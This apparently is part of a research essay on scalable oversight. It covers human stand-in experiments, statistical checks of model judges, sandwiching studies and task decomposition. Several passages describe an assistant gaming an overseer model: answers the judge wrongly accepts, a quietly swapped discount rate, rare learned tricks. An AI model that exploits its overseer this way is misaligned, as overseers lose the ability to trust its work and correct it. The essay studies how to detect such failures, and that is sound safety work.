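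Some failures are harder to attribute to inexperience. Obfuscated arguments, for instance, still appeared in the physics debates after Barnes and Christiano changed the rules. If a problem persists after several attempted fixes and someone can explain its mechanism, it is much better evidence against a method than a slow first session.

Amplification could still work even if small trees always failed. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, an assistant can still learn from a person working with ten copies of it, even if that team does only 10 percent better than one copy alone. The most damaging result from human experiments would therefore be that skilled overseers helped by a capable assistant did no better than the assistant alone. Ought's experiments couldn't produce that result because they had no AI assistant.

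### If models will do most of the overseeing

Another response is that the inference from stand-ins to people is unnecessary, because people won't do most of the overseeing. Paying them to do it would cost too much. Irving and Askell couldn't rule out that aligning a very advanced system would take thousands to tens of thousands of people and millions to tens of millions of short interactions, even with knowledge from books and the internet to reduce the number. In the 2018 proposal, Christiano and colleagues already allowed for a gradual handover, in which a sophisticated enough assistant might take over even the choice of subquestions, and later help to weigh the answers.

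Some recent practice fits this view. Deep Cogito describes training with no separate overseer, and Anthropic's Claude agents beat human researchers at devising methods of weak supervision. But the agents' work could be scored against known answers, and Anthropic's later automated research covered only problems with public benchmarks. These examples are evidence that companies delegate work to AI when they can check the results, but much weaker evidence that they will delegate judgments nobody can check.

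The argument can also be made by induction. People align one model, that model helps to align a slightly more capable one, and so on, so people only have to get the first step right. How many steps this works for depends on how reliably each one preserves the intended standard. If each handover preserves it with a probability of 99 percent, independently of the others, the chance that it survives 20 handovers is about 82 percent. At 95 percent, the chance is about 36 percent. An experiment with today's model as overseer tests one step. Reward models have been found to suit one student and not another, which is a reason to retest when the student changes.

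Models that oversee other models still need a standard to apply, and someone has to choose it. This is also true outside amplification. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on mathematical ways to estimate how a model will behave from its internal workings, an approach far removed from human judging. Yet *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists "something to align to" among the ingredients of ARC's plan. This is a well-defined function that scores how good an output or a state of the world is, though it may be too slow to use in practice.

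Writing the standard down might take only a few people, but checking that models follow it is harder. Suppose a city tells its model overseer to discount future money at 3 percent a year, and somewhere in a tree of several thousand questions the model uses 8 percent instead. The final report recommends the transit design that is cheaper to build, gives sensible reasons, and contains no false statement about either design. An official who reads only the report would have no reason to object. To find the mistake, someone would have to look at the right part of the tree and notice that the rate is not the one the city chose. Ought's judges found this kind of work difficult when evidence was missing.

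If models do nearly all the overseeing, researchers need to know whether people can tell when a model has stopped applying the standard they gave it, rather than whether people could run the whole tree. A model can't stand in for people in an experiment that tests this, because it might accept the same departure from the standard as the model it is checking.

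## How can a small human sample check a stand-in?

A researcher can have a model do most of the overseeing and have people judge a small random sample of the same work. The sample shows how much the model's judgments differ from people's, so the researcher can estimate how people would have judged the thousands of items they never saw.

### Can the model replace a person?

Agreement rates alone don't settle this, because nobody has fixed how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test with a yes-or-no result. The test needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items:

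1. The people and the model all label the items.
2. The researcher leaves one person out and, for each item, compares how well the model's label and that person's label match the labels of the others.
3. $\rho^f$ is the share of items on which the model matches the others at least as well as the left-out person does. $\rho^h$ is the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
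4. The model beats that person if $\rho^f$ is greater than $\rho^h - \varepsilon$ by more than chance would explain. The number ε is an allowance for the model being cheaper.
5. The researcher repeats this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for skilled workers, and 0.1 for crowdworkers.

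Suppose Anna is the person left out. On 100 items, the model matches the others better than she does 12 times, she does better 18 times, and they tie 70 times. The model's score, $\rho^f$, is then 0.82, and Anna's, $\rho^h$, is 0.88. If Anna is an expert, the allowance is 0.2, so the model has to beat 0.68, which it clearly does. If she is a crowdworker, the allowance is 0.1, so it has to beat 0.78, and its lead of 0.04 could easily be chance. In both cases the model was slightly worse than Anna. The allowance makes sense for a company that wants cheap labels, but less so for a researcher who wants to know what would have happened with people.

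Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten sets of data. For nine of the sets, at least one model passed, sometimes only after seeing worked examples. The exception was a set in which experts compared two chatbot conversations, which is the closest of the ten to an overseer's work. The models were from the generation of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, and newer ones might pass. Results also varied within a set of skin lesion pictures, where the models passed when they judged colour but struggled with shape. An overseer model would therefore need a separate test for each of its jobs.

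*AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to data in which different people judged different items, as they would if each saw only a few subquestions. It compares agreement within all-human panels with agreement in panels where the model replaces one person. About 100 items are often enough for the test, and models passed it in about half of the real-world setups.

The original test uses the group's labels as the best available guide to the truth, so a model scores lower when it correctly identifies something the whole group missed. If most of Ought's judges overlooked the same missing evidence, a model that identified it would look like a bad annotator. Weak annotators also make the test easier to pass, so Calderon and colleagues want researchers to report how well the annotators agreed with one another.

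They also prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, the ideal model by this measure always gives the majority's answer. The single GPT-4 prompt in *AlpacaFarm* matched the majority slightly better than a crowdworker did, but an effect seen with people did not appear with that prompt until the researchers added noise. So passing the test is a reason to use a model as a judge, but it is not enough to show that an experiment would turn out the same with the model as with people.

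### Correcting the model's average

A model that fails the test can still be useful if people measure its errors. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. To estimate how often people would accept an assistant's answers, the researcher takes the model's average and adds the average difference between people and model on a paired sample, which both have judged:

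$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_i - f(X_i)\bigr)$$

Here $f$ is the model's verdict and $Y$ the person's, with 1 for accept and 0 for reject. Only the model judges the $N$ answers $\tilde{X}_i$, and both judge the $n$ answers $X_i$. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

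where $\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the difference between the two verdicts and $\sigma^2_f$ is the variance of the model's verdicts.

Suppose the model judges 1,000 answers and accepts 82 percent. It also accepts 82 of a separate 100 answers, while people judging the same 100 accept 70. The human rate is 12 points lower, so the corrected estimate is 82 − 12 = 70 percent. A researcher using the model alone would have reported 82 percent with a standard error of 1.2 points, which doesn't account for the model's bias of about 12 points.

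The correction removes the model's bias, but it may not save much human work. Suppose the model and the people disagree on 20 of the 100 answers, with the model alone accepting 16 and the people alone accepting 4. The corrected estimate then has a standard error of about 4.5 points. Without the model, the 100 human verdicts would have given an estimate of 70 percent with a standard error of 4.6 points. Adding the 1,000 model verdicts reduces the standard error about as much as adding five human verdicts would, and even a million model verdicts wouldn't bring it below 4.3 points.

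Fewer disagreements make the model more useful. People accept 70 percent in every row of this table:

| Model accepts | Disagreements in 100 | Standard error | Standard error with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 30 | 5.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 82% | 20 | 4.5 points | 4.1 points |
| 82% | 12 | 3.5 points | 3.3 points |
| 72% | 4 | 2.4 points | 2.3 points |

(Twelve is the smallest possible number of disagreements when the model accepts 12 more answers than people do.)

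With four disagreements, the 100 human verdicts are as informative as about 350 would be without the model. With 30 disagreements, using the model makes the estimate worse. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes the remedy shown in the last column, which is to multiply the model's verdicts by a weight λ wherever they appear in the formula. Setting λ = 0 removes the model's effect, and λ = 1 gives the original formula. A suitable λ keeps the variance no larger than that of the human sample alone. With 20 disagreements, the best λ is about 0.53.

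Comparing two training methods takes more data. If each method has its own paired sample of 100 with 20 disagreements, the standard error of the difference is about 6.3 points, so a lead of less than about 12 points could be due to chance. Many of the differences between methods in earlier experiments were smaller than that.

The calculation assumes that both sets of answers come from the same source and that nobody has adjusted the model to fit the paired sample. A researcher who rewrites the prompt until the model agrees with people on those 100 answers needs another 100 to measure how often the model disagrees with them.

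The method also requires outputs that can be averaged, so it suits accept-or-reject verdicts better than subquestions. A model can choose a different subquestion than a person would without making an error.

### Why one check is not enough

Training changes the answers that the overseer has to judge. An assistant trained to win a model's approval will tend to find answers that the model wrongly accepts, and a sample taken before training contains few such answers. The 2024 survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* similarly warns that a model used as an evaluator may have hidden biases or be exploited by a more powerful model.

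Suppose the model accepts 82 percent of answers before training and people accept 70 percent, as in the example. After training, the model accepts 95 percent and people would accept 68 percent. A researcher who still subtracts the old 12-point gap would estimate that people accept 83 percent and conclude that the assistant has improved by 13 points, when by people's standards it has got slightly worse. With a new paired sample, the researcher would find that the gap had grown to 27 points.

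The paired sample therefore has to be redrawn in every round of training:

1. The researcher picks new answers at random from the current assistant, including answers to subquestions at each level.
2. The overseer model and people judge the same answers, and the people don't see the model's verdicts.
3. The researcher calculates the new difference and compares it with earlier rounds.
4. If the gap has grown by more than chance would explain, training stops until someone has found the cause.

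With 100 answers in each sample, a rise from 12 to 27 points would probably stand out from chance, but detecting a rise of 5 points would take nearly 600 answers per sample. Rare failures are also easy to miss. If the assistant uses a learned trick on 1 percent of questions, a random sample of 100 has a 37 percent chance of containing no example of it.

The checks still take much less time than full human oversight. Ten rounds with 100 answers each would take about 17 hours at a minute per answer, whereas a person working at the same speed would need 100 to 400 hours to answer every query that the 2018 program answered for one task. The one-minute figure is a guess, and difficult answers would take much longer.

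Drawing a new sample of human judgments can't reveal an error that people make too. If the assistant learns to write wrong answers that both the model and the people accept, the two will agree more often and the model will look like a better stand-in than before. Catching these errors requires someone who knows more than the ordinary human judges.

### Experts who only check the outcome

In Cotra's sandwiching design, non-experts oversee a model and experts check the result. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe it as two loops in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. In the inner loop, the non-experts work with the model until they are convinced it does the task well, and then the experts compare it with a model trained under their own supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers improve the oversight method and start again. The goal is a method that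 works on the first attempt, without an expert to correct it.

The experts have to stay out of the inner loop, and the non-experts can't use anything the experts have written. In Ought's experiment, by contrast, the oracle participants supplied answers while the other participants were still working.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version. Participants could chat with the model, a 52-billion-parameter assistant from Anthropic, but could not train it. Existing answer keys replaced the experts. One task used exam questions from MMLU, which covers many school and professional subjects. The other used questions from QuALITY about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each of these questions, so that nobody could read the whole story. Each participant answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it.

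| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Some participants came close to doing the overseer's job in amplification by splitting a question for fresh copies of an assistant. On the exam questions, they asked the model for definitions and single facts before asking for help with the whole question. They also turned each of the four options into a separate true-or-false question and restarted the conversation in between to keep the model's earlier answers out of its context. However, nobody then trained the model on the results.

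Each task had only five participants, and Bowman and colleagues left out one from each because those two scored 84 and 89 percent alone, too high to count as non-experts. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which real overseers couldn't. That seems to have taught them little, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7 percent between the first and second halves of the assisted work. Overconfidence is a bigger worry, because when the weighted vote on an exam question reached 99 percent confidence, the highest possible, it was right only 81 percent of the time.

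Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these data in *Confirmation bias* and suggest a simpler explanation for the gains. People may have answered the exam questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. People who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right, which fits this explanation, though this could also be because people talked longer about harder questions.

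By a rough calculation, this strategy could account for the whole gain on the exam questions. If people either know an answer or guess among four options, a score of 57.2 percent means they know about 43 percent. If they accept the model's answer on the other 57 percent of questions, and the model gets 57.2 percent of those right, they end up with 75.6 percent, close to the actual score of 75.4. For the stories, the same calculation gives 72 percent, about 5 points below the actual score, perhaps because participants could ask for quotes and look them up. This assumes that the model does equally well on the questions people don't know. If those questions are harder for the model too, accepting its answers would help less, and people must have done some real checking.

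The distinction matters because people's own knowledge gives them less of an advantage as models learn more. Recchia and colleagues therefore tested 192 people on questions that were hard without specialist knowledge and that GPT-4 answered correctly 75 percent of the time. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which helped when the model was wrong but did not help overall. In a further study, people researched the model's long answers online, some with a research plan from the model and some without. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong.

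Recchia and colleagues also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. A sandwiching experiment should therefore compare its overseers with people who accept every answer the model gives.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) keeps the experts' role but makes the task less like an exam. The non-expert wants a piece of software but can't fully specify it or check the finished product. An expert judges only how well the result matches what the non-expert wanted, and takes no part in producing it.

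Sandwiching could also check a stand-in directly, if researchers ran the same task with a model in place of the non-experts and had the same experts mark both results. But the design needs experts whose answers everyone can accept as better. For example, an engineer can correct a non-engineer about maintenance costs, but not about how much the city should care about costs thirty years from now.

### Testing whether a split helps people

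*Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* used human data to teach models which splits are useful. People had to repair faulty programs that GPT-4 had written for programming contests. A language model, by default GPT-4 again, first divided each program into smaller functions and described what each was for. The researchers scored a split by how quickly and how fully people could repair the program:

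$$\eta = \int_0^T \text{eval}(A_t)\,dt$$

Here $A_t$ is the program after a person has worked on it for time $t$, and eval is the share of test cases it passes. A split gets a high score if the program passes many tests early on. After each repair, people also wrote down how the split had helped or hindered them.

The researchers chose five pairs of better and worse splits from these records and put them into prompts for GPT-4. Using these examples, GPT-4 criticized a proposed split, revised it, and picked the most promising of several revisions. The researchers then tested the results on 30 new problems. The study involved 30 programmers and 177 hours of work in total.

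| Group | Repaired programs that passed every test, without splitting | With the learned splits |
|---|---|---|
| 11 experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |
| 19 non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% |

The non-experts did slightly better with the splits than the experts did without them. They also took 12 minutes instead of 40 to pass an average of 68 percent of test cases. The splits helped very little on easy problems, and most of the gain came from hard ones.

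People who compared two splits without repairing the programs picked the more helpful one 49.5 percent of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4 picked correctly 66.7 percent of the time without the human examples and 78.1 percent with them. So asking people to rate a model's subquestions without using them would be a poor check on how well the model splits tasks. Researchers would learn more by giving people the subquestions and measuring how well they do the task.

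The study could make that kind of measurement because test cases show whether a program works. It also split up finished programs, which is easier than choosing subquestions for a problem nobody has solved. The researchers did not test the splits on programs with the kind of subtle errors people tend to overlook, so it is unclear whether splitting would have helped Ought's judges catch the omissions they missed.
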